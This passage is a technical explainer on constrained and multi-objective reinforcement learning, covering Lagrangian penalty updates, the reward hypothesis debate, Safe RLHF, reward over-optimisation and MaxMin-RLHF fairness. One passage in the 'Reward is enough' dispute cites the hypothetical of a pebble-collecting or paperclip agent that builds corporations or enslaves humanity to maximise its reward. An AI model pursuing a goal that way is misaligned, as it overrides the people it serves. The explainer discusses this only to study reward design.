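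A designer might try to get the same behaviour from ordinary reinforcement learning by charging a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. Action A is then worth 10 − 4λ, and action B is still worth 2:

| λ | Value of A | Value of B | Optimal policies | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Always A | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 2 | Always A | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Every policy | Anything from 0 to 4 |
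| 2.1 | 1.6 | 2 | Always B | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | Always B | 0 |

At λ = 2 the right policy is optimal, but so is always taking A, which causes four times the permitted expected harm. No other Markov reward would fix this, because a Markov reward can never make a randomising policy the only optimum. If the optimum test, the weaker of the two, requires the right policy to be the only optimum, then the cap fails that test too.

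The value λ = 2 is still useful to the designer because it measures how much expected reward the agent would gain for each extra unit of expected harm allowed. Raising the cap from 1 to 2 would let the agent take A half the time, which would increase its expected reward by 2, to 6.

The occupancy measures explain why the best policy randomises. J₁ and J₂ are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the cap cuts the polytope of achievable occupancy measures along a hyperplane. The best remaining point is a corner of what is left, and that corner can lie partway along one of the original edges, between two deterministic policies.

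In the example, a cap of 4 or more has no effect, while a cap strictly between 0 and 4 changes both the full policy ranking and the best policy. A cap can also change the ranking without changing the best policy. If the agent had a third action with a reward of 6 and a cost of 9, a cap of 5 would move that action below B but leave A first. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces the ranking of their version unless every policy meets the cap, no policy gets below it, or the reward and the constraint rank all policies the same way. This follows from their theorem that a single reward can reproduce only linear weightings of several rewards.

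### Szepesvári's argument against the reward hypothesis

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) uses constrained problems to question the claim that a single reward can express every goal. He thinks the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. One of his examples is a government that must limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

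He begins by noting that ordinary Markov decision processes always have a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal whatever the distribution of starting states. To show that constrained problems can lack such a policy, he gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left the agent can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. Only rewards from the first step count. The main reward is 1 for moving right or for being on the right, and 0 for staying on the left. A second reward is the same except that moving right scores −1. The average of this second reward must be at least 0.

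The best policy on the left moves right with probability 1/4 if 80% of runs start there, and with probability 2/3 if only 60% do. Runs that start on the right earn a positive second reward, which offsets the negative second reward from moving right. The best policy on the left therefore depends on how often the agent starts on the right, even though it has no decision to make there.

Even with the best possible λ, adding up the rewards and solving an ordinary problem may not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls the belief that it will the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary problem always has a deterministic solution, but in the constrained problem every deterministic policy may be worse than the best one. He compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy gives her the same average winnings, but only playing each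 move a third of the time herself leaves Bob nothing to exploit if he changes his strategy. Fixing λ in advance is like fixing Bob's strategy, because it removes the reason to choose the right policy among those that tie.

He concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with such constraints. He still recommends understanding the simpler case of a single reward first, and methods for that case turn out to be useful parts of methods for constrained problems.

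In practice, people may not accept agents that randomise. Szepesvári himself notes that choosing what customers see on a website at random makes it harder to hold anyone accountable or to explain the result. Little randomness is needed, since with n constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, but forbidding it makes the problem much harder. Linear programming can find the best randomising policy, while even checking whether any deterministic policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard. Eugene Feinberg proved this by encoding the search for a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its home city. A floor and a cap at the same value then force its expected return to match that of a trip that comes home every N steps, where N is the number of cities.

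### Replies to the argument

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply that constrained objectives are not always goals in the sense they think the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories and list the rules such a preference must obey for a Markov reward to express it. One rule, the independence axiom, is that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which is preferred.

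Their example has four possible histories, and the objective is to maximise one reward while keeping the average of a second non-negative. An even lottery over two of the histories is preferred to a third history because the lottery meets the constraint and the third history violates it. If the lottery and the third history are each mixed evenly with a history that has plenty of the second reward, both mixtures meet the constraint. The mixture containing the third history is now preferred because it earns more of the first reward.

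The two-action example behaves the same way. With a cap of 1 on expected harm, B ranks above A because A exceeds the cap. Replacing each action with a lottery that gives B with probability 0.75 and the original action otherwise reverses the ranking. The lottery built from A has an expected harm of 1, which is within the cap, and an expected reward of 4, while the lottery built from B still has an expected reward of 2.

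Bowling and colleagues argue that constrained objectives can also violate continuity. This axiom requires that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Let X be the best policy in the example, which takes A with probability 0.25, let Y be B and let Z be A. X is already at the cap of 1 on expected harm, so mixing in any A exceeds the cap and makes the result worse than B. With no A mixed in, the result is X, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

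This reply is compatible with Szepesvári's mathematics. The remaining disagreement is over whether a preference that violates these axioms should count as a goal, which is a question about rationality. The reply also applies only to objectives that someone holds as a final aim. A company that must comply with an emissions limit, for example, has a constrained problem whether or not the limit reflects a coherent preference.

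Another possible reply is to put the coin toss into the environment. If the agent sees a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, a reward of 1 for A on heads, −1 for A on tails and 0 for B makes the right behaviour the only optimum. But the designer has to solve the hard part of the problem, finding the probability 0.25, before writing this reward. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, agree that no stationary reward can express such goals in general. They treat constrained problems as one case of a larger class, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and action.

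### Adjusting the penalty during training

Although no fixed λ works in the example, an algorithm can find the best policy by changing λ as it trains. Lagrangian methods, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, combine the reward and the constraint into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J₁(π) − λ · (J₂(π) − c)

The algorithm changes the policy to raise L and changes λ, which must not become negative, to lower it. In practice it repeats three steps:

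1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected reward and expected cost.
2. Adjust the policy slightly in the direction that increases the expected value of reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the expected cost is above the cap, and lower it if the expected cost is below.

In the second step the agent trains on a single reward, so a designer can reuse existing gradient-based algorithms, although the reward keeps changing. The best policy no longer needs to be the only optimum of any one reward, as long as it is at a point where the updates leave both the policy and λ unchanged. In the two-action example, this point is p = 0.25 and λ = 2. If λ were fixed at 2, the agent could stay at p = 0.5 indefinitely, but when λ can change, the excess cost at p = 0.5 raises λ above 2 and p starts to fall.

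Training may still never settle there. As p falls from 0.5, λ keeps rising until p reaches 0.25. By then λ is well above 2, so p continues to fall. The expected cost is now below the cap, so λ falls too, but p only starts rising again once λ drops below 2, and p then overshoots 0.25 in the other direction.

The derivative of L with respect to p is 8 − 4λ, and λ changes in proportion to 4p − 1. If the algorithm updates both at once with step size η, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² at every step. With a step size of 0.05, the growth is 4% per step, so p and λ spiral outwards until p reaches 0 or 1.

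Szepesvári's remedy is to update λ faster than the policy. He simulated an agent with one state and two actions that must take the less rewarding action at least half the time. When λ was updated faster, the probability of that action converged to one half. When the policy was updated faster, λ converged to its correct value, but the policy kept swinging between the two deterministic policies.

He was surprised that almost all the papers he found that use two speeds update λ at the slower one. He includes *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) among them, an early paper that combined the Lagrangian approach with neural networks. He suspects that researchers prefer this order because it simplifies the analysis and lets them use existing algorithms unchanged. His own proposal lacks a complete proof, and he finds the oscillations and slow convergence worrying even in the version that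 works.

Averaging also helps. If p and λ travel round a circle centred on the solution, p averages 0.25 over a full circle, even if it is almost never at that value. The designer could therefore save the policy at many points during training and choose one at random for each run. However, users of a language model generally want a single final model, so researchers have recently looked for algorithms whose last policy is good. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an "optimistic" method. Optimistic methods use recent gradients to predict the next one, which damps the circling.

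Another option is to keep the penalty fixed but apply it only to the part of the expected cost above the cap:

J₁ − κ · max(0, J₂ − c)

With κ = 3, the two-action example scores 2 at p = 0, 4 at p = 0.25, 3 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1, so the right policy, p = 0.25, is the only optimum. This works because the maximum, which is nonlinear, is applied after averaging over runs. If the designer penalised the excess in each run instead, every use of A would incur a penalty of 3 · 3 = 9, and the agent would always take B. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty when training language models.

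### Safe RLHF

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. In this setting a run is usually one response to one prompt. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since refusing every request is harmless but unhelpful.

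*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers first labelled each response for safety by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model should give positive numbers to harmful responses and negative numbers to safe ones. Separating the two judgements seems to have made the crowdworkers' task easier. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

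The language model then maximises its expected reward subject to a cap on its expected cost. A moving average of recent costs determines the change in λ:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − cap)

Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. For example, if λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the average cost exceeds the cap by 2, then ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08. The cap was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

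Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators' preferences put Beaver-v3 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

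These results reflect the whole procedure, including the new prompts and the separate labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the cap. A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 still rated them below Safe RLHF.

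Szepesvári's argument does not carry over directly to RLHF, because RLHF also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It is a curved function of the policy, so it breaks ties between policies. If the agent in the two-action example is penalised by 0.1 times the KL divergence from a policy that takes A and B equally often, then with λ fixed at about 2.03, the only optimal policy takes A about a quarter of the time. But small changes in λ change this policy a lot. At λ = 1.93 the agent takes A about 94% of the time, and at λ = 2.13 less than 1%.

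With such a penalty, a good fixed weight can exist, and adjusting λ mainly helps because the designer doesn't have to find that weight by trial and error. The seven weights in the experiment were far apart, so a weight between them might have matched Safe RLHF.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that process images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response. That paper also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

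### Capping the reward itself

A cap can also apply to the reward model's score. Reward models only approximate human judgment, and beyond a certain point higher scores go with worse human ratings, a problem called over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues study this problem with several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They find that the point at which a score stops being useful depends strongly on how the reward models are correlated, so testing each one separately can give the wrong limits.

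One method stops the language model from exceeding each reward model's useful range. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method for comparison, explains that it reverses the usual roles. The main objective is to stay close to the original language model, as measured by KL divergence, and the constraints require the reward scores to reach their targets. The weights on the reward models are Lagrange multipliers that change during training, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

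The designer still has to find the targets. For the reimplementation, the researchers trained models to maximise the reward score without a KL penalty and plotted the results against a "gold" model that stood in for human judgment. This requires extra training runs and a trusted second measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a version that searches for the targets during a single run.

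As with the apple-buying agents, individual results can miss the target even when the average hits it, so many responses can still score above the range where the reward model is reliable.

### Average harm and harm in each run

The same weakness is more serious when the capped quantity is harm. In the two-action example, the best policy under a cap of 1 on expected cost produces a cost of 4 in a quarter of all runs. Stricter caps give different results:

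| Restriction | Probability of A | Expected reward | Runs with a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 25% |
| Cost above 1 in at most 5% of runs | 0.05 | 2.4 | 5% |
| Cost at most 1 in every run | 0 | 2 | None |

A cap on expected harm doesn't limit how severe the harm can be in a single run. A policy that causes 1,000 units of harm once in a thousand runs on average, and none otherwise, has an expected harm of 1 per run, so it meets any cap of 1 or more.

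The cap on every run is easier to state with a single reward, even though it is stricter. If the agent pays a large enough penalty whenever a run's cost exceeds 1, it always takes B, and the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. (If costs build up over several steps, the state must again include the running total.)

A cap on average cost is equivalent to a cap on the cost of every run when the cap is zero and costs are never negative, because any run with a positive cost would push the average above zero. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses a cap of zero to forbid certain transitions.

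In Safe RLHF, safe responses have negative costs, which can offset the costs of harmful ones. If nine responses each have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −3, which meets the cap used in the later rounds even though one response in ten is seriously harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they capped the average instead. They tightened the cap to control how often harmful responses occur, but a cap on the average controls this only indirectly. The cost model also makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or harmful.

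If the designer replaces every negative cost with 0 before averaging, safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones. The ten responses then have an average cost of 1.5, and a cap of 0 would require all ten to be safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise defines safety for each pair of prompt and response, and counts a response as safe only if its cost is at most 0.

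Even the average cap may not hold outside training, because the algorithm estimates the expected cost from a limited sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and presents a method designed to provide one. The paper on inference-time alignment also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Such a constraint can distinguish a model whose responses all cost about −3 from one that mixes very safe responses with a few very harmful ones.

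## Balancing the expected returns of several groups

A designer who wants an agent to treat several groups fairly can give each group its own reward and judge a policy by a function of all the expected returns, f(J₁, …, Jₖ). A cap on expected harm, by contrast, protects people only up to a level chosen in advance. The simplest function is the minimum, which is the expected return of the worst-off group. Another is the product, which economists call Nash welfare and which is zero if any group's expected return is zero. A designer can also sort the expected returns from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest. These weights depend on rank, so a group loses weight when its expected return overtakes another group's.

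Suppose a mobile clinic has one day to serve two villages. It can spend the whole day in the first village (option X) or the second (option Y), or it can divide the day between them and lose a fifth of it on the road (option Z). Each village's reward is the share of a day's care it receives:

| Policy | J₁ | J₂ | Average | Minimum | Product | Ranked weighting (2/3 on the lower, 1/3 on the higher) |
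|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Even mixture of X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Under the average, the even mixture ties with X and Y. The other three functions rank it first, so they change which policy is best. Replacing the product with its square root would change the course of training but not the ranking of policies, because the square root is strictly increasing.

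### Why a single reward can only weight the groups

Skalse and Abate's main theorem applies to any objective that ranks policies by J₁, …, Jₖ alone. If some Markov reward reproduces the ranking in the same environment and with the same discount factor, then so does a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. A designer therefore only has to check weighted sums to find out whether any Markov reward gives the right ranking.

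The proof in their supplement uses the fact that expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure m(π):

1. Each group's expected return is Rᵢ · m(π). Stacking the k rewards as the rows of a matrix M gives M · m(π) = (J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)).
2. Suppose a reward R reproduces the ranking. Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ must tie, since the ranking depends on nothing else, so they also have the same expected return under R.
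3. The same holds for points that no policy achieves, as long as they lie in the flat space that contains the achievable occupancy measures. Take two such points with the same values under M and shrink both towards a point inside the achievable region until they are achievable themselves. Their values under M are still equal, so by step 2 their values under R are equal. Because R is linear, those values must have been equal before the shrinking too.
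4. The value of a point under R therefore depends only on its values under M. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of those values, plus perhaps a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

For step 3, Skalse and Abate cite a lemma that the achievable region is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary. The lemma is too strong as stated, because deterministic policies are achievable and lie on the boundary, but the proof only needs the region to have one interior point.

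The weights on the villages' expected returns can be negative. A reward of 1 for Z and 0 for X and Y makes Z the clinic's only optimal policy. This reward gives J = 5 − 5J₁ − 5J₂, so it ranks policies higher the less total care they provide. Every other reward that makes Z the only optimal policy also puts a negative weight on both villages.

The theorem extends a result John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a finite set of outcomes, several individuals with their own utility functions, and a utility function for the group. He assumed that if two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the outcomes are runs and the utilities are returns. But there may be infinitely many runs, and an agent can only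 produce the lotteries its environment allows. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general under these conditions, so their version needs a separate proof.

A single reward fixes the rate at which one group's return can be traded for another's. If the clinic weights both villages equally, moving an hour of care from one to the other does not change the objective, whether the village that loses it had a full day of care or only that hour. With the minimum, the product or the ranked weighting, the rate depends on which group has the lower expected return.

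### Lexicographic, worst-case and threshold-counting objectives

The theorem implies that a Markov reward can reproduce an objective only if the objective is a strictly monotonic function of some weighted sum. Skalse and Abate use this condition to test several common objectives.

A lexicographic objective ranks policies by the first group's expected return and uses the second group's only to break ties. Call a reward trivial if all policies tie under it, and call two rewards equivalent if they rank policies identically and opposite if they rank them in reverse. No single Markov reward gives the lexicographic ranking if at least two of the groups' rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. Otherwise, the non-trivial reward with the highest priority determines the ranking by itself.

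Giving the second village a small weight, as in R₁ + 0.01 · R₂, only approximates the lexicographic ranking. A clinic that chooses X 40% of the time and Y 60% of the time gives the villages (0.4, 0.6). One that chooses Z 99.9% of the time and X otherwise gives them (0.4006, 0.3996). The second policy is lexicographically better, but it scores 0.4046 under the weighted reward, while the first scores 0.406. With a smaller weight, the same error occurs between policies whose first returns are closer together. If the clinic could not randomise, there would be only three policies to rank, and a small enough weight would reproduce the lexicographic ranking.

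For the minimum, an exception arises when one group has the lowest expected return under every policy, since that group's reward alone then gives the right ranking. A single group's reward can also be enough when the worse-off group varies between policies. For example, if J₂ is always twice J₁, group 1 is worse off when J₁ is positive and group 2 is worse off when J₁ is negative. The minimum still rises whenever J₁ rises, so R₁ gives the right ranking.

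The third objective counts how many groups reach a threshold. No Markov reward reproduces this objective unless, for each group, all policies reach the threshold or none do. For example, with a threshold of 0.4 for each village, a mixture of X and Y scores 2 if it chooses X between 40% and 60% of the time, and 1 otherwise. The score jumps at these two points, which rules out a Markov reward for the same reason the jump in the fishing boat's step function does.

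Skalse and Abate also suggest a smooth version of the minimum for use in training. It averages the expected returns Jᵢ with weights proportional to e^(−αJᵢ), and approaches the true minimum as α grows. However, it can fall when the better-off group gains. With α = 5, it is 0.054 for expected returns of (0.2, 0) but only 0.007 for (1, 0). The function −(1/α) · ln Σ e^(−αJᵢ) also approximates the minimum for large α, and it never falls when a group gains.

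### The minimum of the averages and the average of the minimum

The clinic's best policy is to toss a coin between X and Y if the objective is the minimum of the expected returns, a criterion called scalarised expected returns. However, in every run of this policy, one village gets no care. If the clinic instead takes the minimum return in each run and then averages over runs, a criterion called expected scalarised returns, the coin toss scores 0 and Z scores 0.4.

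*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the first criterion when a user benefits from many executions of a policy, as with the video company above, and the second when the user benefits from a single execution, as with the patient. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes a stricter condition for the first criterion from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, which is that the policy "will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes".

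The clinic shows why accumulation matters. Suppose it works for several days and what counts for each village is its total care over the whole period. The expected total for whichever village ends up with less is then:

| Days | Coin toss between X and Y every morning | Z every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 4 |
| 16 | 6.43 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 46.0 | 40 |

The coin toss overtakes Z at 16 days, and after 100 days it comes fairly close to the 50 days of care that each village can expect on average. But if the villages have emergencies that can't wait until the next day, care doesn't accumulate in this way, and Z is better however long the clinic operates.

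A clinic that remembers where it went yesterday can do better still by alternating between the villages, which gives each exactly half the days over any even number of days. Skalse and Abate suggest, as an intuition for their results, that the best policy under the minimum may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. This is true of the expected minimum, but under the minimum of expected returns memory gives no advantage, because every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same expected returns.

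Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show why a policy may need memory when the function is inside the average. In their example, a taxi robot starts in neighbourhood A and has three time steps left before it must recharge. Its best options are three rides in A, two rides in B, or one ride in each. One ride in each has the highest product, but no weighting of the two neighbourhoods selects it. The taxi has to serve a customer in A and then leave for B, so its behaviour in A depends on what it has already done. With the product outside the average, the best policy is again a coin toss, this time between three rides in A and two in B. The expected returns are 1.5 and 1, so their product is 1.5, compared with 1 for one ride in each.

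Peng and colleagues replace the usual value of a state with a value V(s, r, t) that depends on the state s, the list r of rewards accumulated so far, and the number t of steps remaining. Without discounting, their rule is

V(s, r, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, r + R(s, a), t − 1)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′, and V(s, r, 0) = f(r). To see why r matters, suppose an agent that maximises the product has accumulated (0, 10) and can now add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). Judged on future rewards alone, the first option is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100. The algorithm rounds accumulated rewards to a grid so that it doesn't have to consider every possible history. Peng and colleagues prove that the result is close to optimal when f is smooth and the number of rewards is fixed.

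According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), most published algorithms use either a weighted sum or the first criterion, and researchers have studied the second much less. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes that the second criterion is more common than the first in game theory.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

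Researchers disagreed publicly in 2021 about the limits of a single reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to find them again, and social intelligence to mislead thieves about where they are. Silver and colleagues define reward as a single number, which they hold can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and risk-averse preferences. They regard methods designed for several objectives as specialised solutions that don't usually generalise. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post on the opposing side, reports that Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective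 problem".

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that a single reward is the special case and multiple rewards the general one, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They accept that one reward may be enough for abilities such as imitation, but argue that weighted sums rule out some trade-offs between objectives and that no single number can represent a lexicographic preference. They also look for several objectives in biology, where pain calls for an immediate response, hunger can wait for hours or days, and the value of food rises and falls with hunger.

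Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments concern safety and flexibility. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for each round pebble it collects and might eventually develop new technologies or build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues find this strikingly similar to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips. In the published version of their reply, they add the example of a self-driving car whose single reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel prices rise sharply, someone has to redefine the reward and retrain the car. A car that learns about each objective separately can prepare policies for different weightings in advance and switch between them immediately.

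Skalse and Abate's theorem supports the claim about lexicographic preferences, but the claim about missing trade-offs needs some qualification. Vamplew and colleagues have in mind options like Z, which no positive weighting of the villages ranks above both X and Y. If the clinic can randomise, however, choosing X or Y with equal probability gives both villages more in expectation than Z does, so the clinic loses nothing by missing Z. The remaining problem is that no weighting can rank this mixture above both X and Y.

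Silver and colleagues could answer that their reward doesn't have to be Markov, because it comes from an environment that can depend on the whole history. The reward at the end of each run could then equal f(G), which would express risk aversion or the expected minimum. It still couldn't express the minimum of expected returns, because the coin toss's average score over runs can't be higher than both X's and Y's.

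The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* is about abilities, so none of this refutes it. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which is about goals. The clinic's agent might learn to drive, diagnose and plan under many different rewards, even if none of them ranked its policies as the villagers would. The theorem matters more for choosing the goals of a capable agent, which is where Vamplew and colleagues see the danger. Their point about flexibility doesn't depend on the theorem, because keeping the rewards separate is useful even to a designer who only combines them in weighted sums.

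### Training a language model for its worst-off group

When f is outside the average, a designer can train with ordinary reinforcement learning methods and keep changing the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective is

∇f(J₁, …, Jₖ) = Σ (∂f/∂Jᵢ) · ∇Jᵢ

At each step, the agent therefore trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on the current expected returns. If f is the logarithm of the product, the weights are 1/Jᵢ, and a group with an expected return of 0.1 gets five times the weight of one with 0.5. If f is the minimum, the worst-off group gets all the weight.

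*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) applies the minimum to language models. Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model, which in effect averages the groups' preferences. Suppose 80% of people choose response A over response B 90% of the time, while the other 20% choose B 90% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of the time, so the reward model gives A the higher score and the language model learns to write responses like A for everyone.

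Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much worse a group does with a language model trained on the pooled reward than with one trained on the group's own reward. The bound rises as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But if two groups have different ideal models, any single model, including one trained on the minimum, must be worse for at least one of them than a model tailored to that group.

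The method first has to discover the groups. It starts with one reward model per group and alternates between two steps: assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, and retraining each model on the people assigned to it. Then, at each iteration of training the language model, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

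The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The model trained on the minimum across the two groups wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

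The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with GPT-4 simulating the people who compared responses. When two groups were equally represented, the pooled reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The method for discovering groups sorted all the simulated users correctly after four iterations, although the researchers had set the number of groups to two.

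Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each model's responses beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's preferences. Each cell gives the win rates for the two groups in percent, with the minority second where the groups were unequal:

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over groups | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
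| Pooled reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Pooled reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The models trained on the minimum did much better for minorities than the models trained on unbalanced data, and no worse for the majorities. But the group reward models were trained on data from users divided evenly between the groups, so the pooled reward with equal groups is a fairer baseline. The win rate of the worse-off group was 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points higher than with that baseline. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

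The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum, because the method differs from the baselines both in learning separate reward models and in combining them with a nonlinear function. A baseline trained on the average of the two group rewards would show how much of the gain comes from the minimum. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule out this baseline, because the average is a single reward.

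Because the minimum applies to each group's average return over many prompts and responses, a language model can score well by writing half its responses for one group and half for the other, which people might not expect. If each user sees only a few responses, a designer might prefer to take the minimum across groups for each response, which would favour responses that both groups find acceptable.

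According to *MPO* (2025), training with competing objectives is unstable, and combining several reward models with reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation. The paper proposes a way to combine preferences by post-processing instead.

### What human comparisons can reveal

Methods like MaxMin-RLHF learn each group's reward from comparisons between responses, but researchers choose the function that combines the groups' expected returns, in this case the minimum. The comparisons can't be used to determine whether the minimum is the right function, because a person's preference for one response over another is evidence about their own reward, not about how much another group should have to give up for it.

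Comparisons don't even fully determine the groups' rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Chakraborty and colleagues use, the probability that someone prefers response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change them. But it can change which group is worst off. If the first village's rewards all rise by 0.3, X gives (1.3, 0) and Y gives (0.3, 1). The best policy under the minimum then chooses X 35% of the time instead of 50%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The size of the differences is also a questionable measure of welfare, because the model assigns larger differences to a group that gives the same answers more consistently, which makes that group appear to have more at stake.

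The three functions depend on these choices of scale to different degrees. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change the ranking under the minimum or the product, but not under a fixed weighted sum. Multiplying one group's rewards by a positive number can change the ranking under the minimum or a weighted sum, but not under the product. A designer who uses the minimum therefore has to choose both the zero point and the unit for each group, for example by deciding what counts as an equally bad outcome for everyone.

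To learn f itself, a designer would need people to compare whole policies by what each group can expect from them. Suppose one policy gives both groups an expected return of 0.4, and another gives more to one group and less to the other. Different functions imply different choices:

| Alternative to (0.4, 0.4) | Minimum | Product | Ranked weighting (2/3, 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | Equal | Unequal | Unequal | Unequal |
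| (1, 0.15) | Equal | Equal | Unequal | Unequal |
| (0.85, 0.05) | Equal | Equal | Equal | Unequal |

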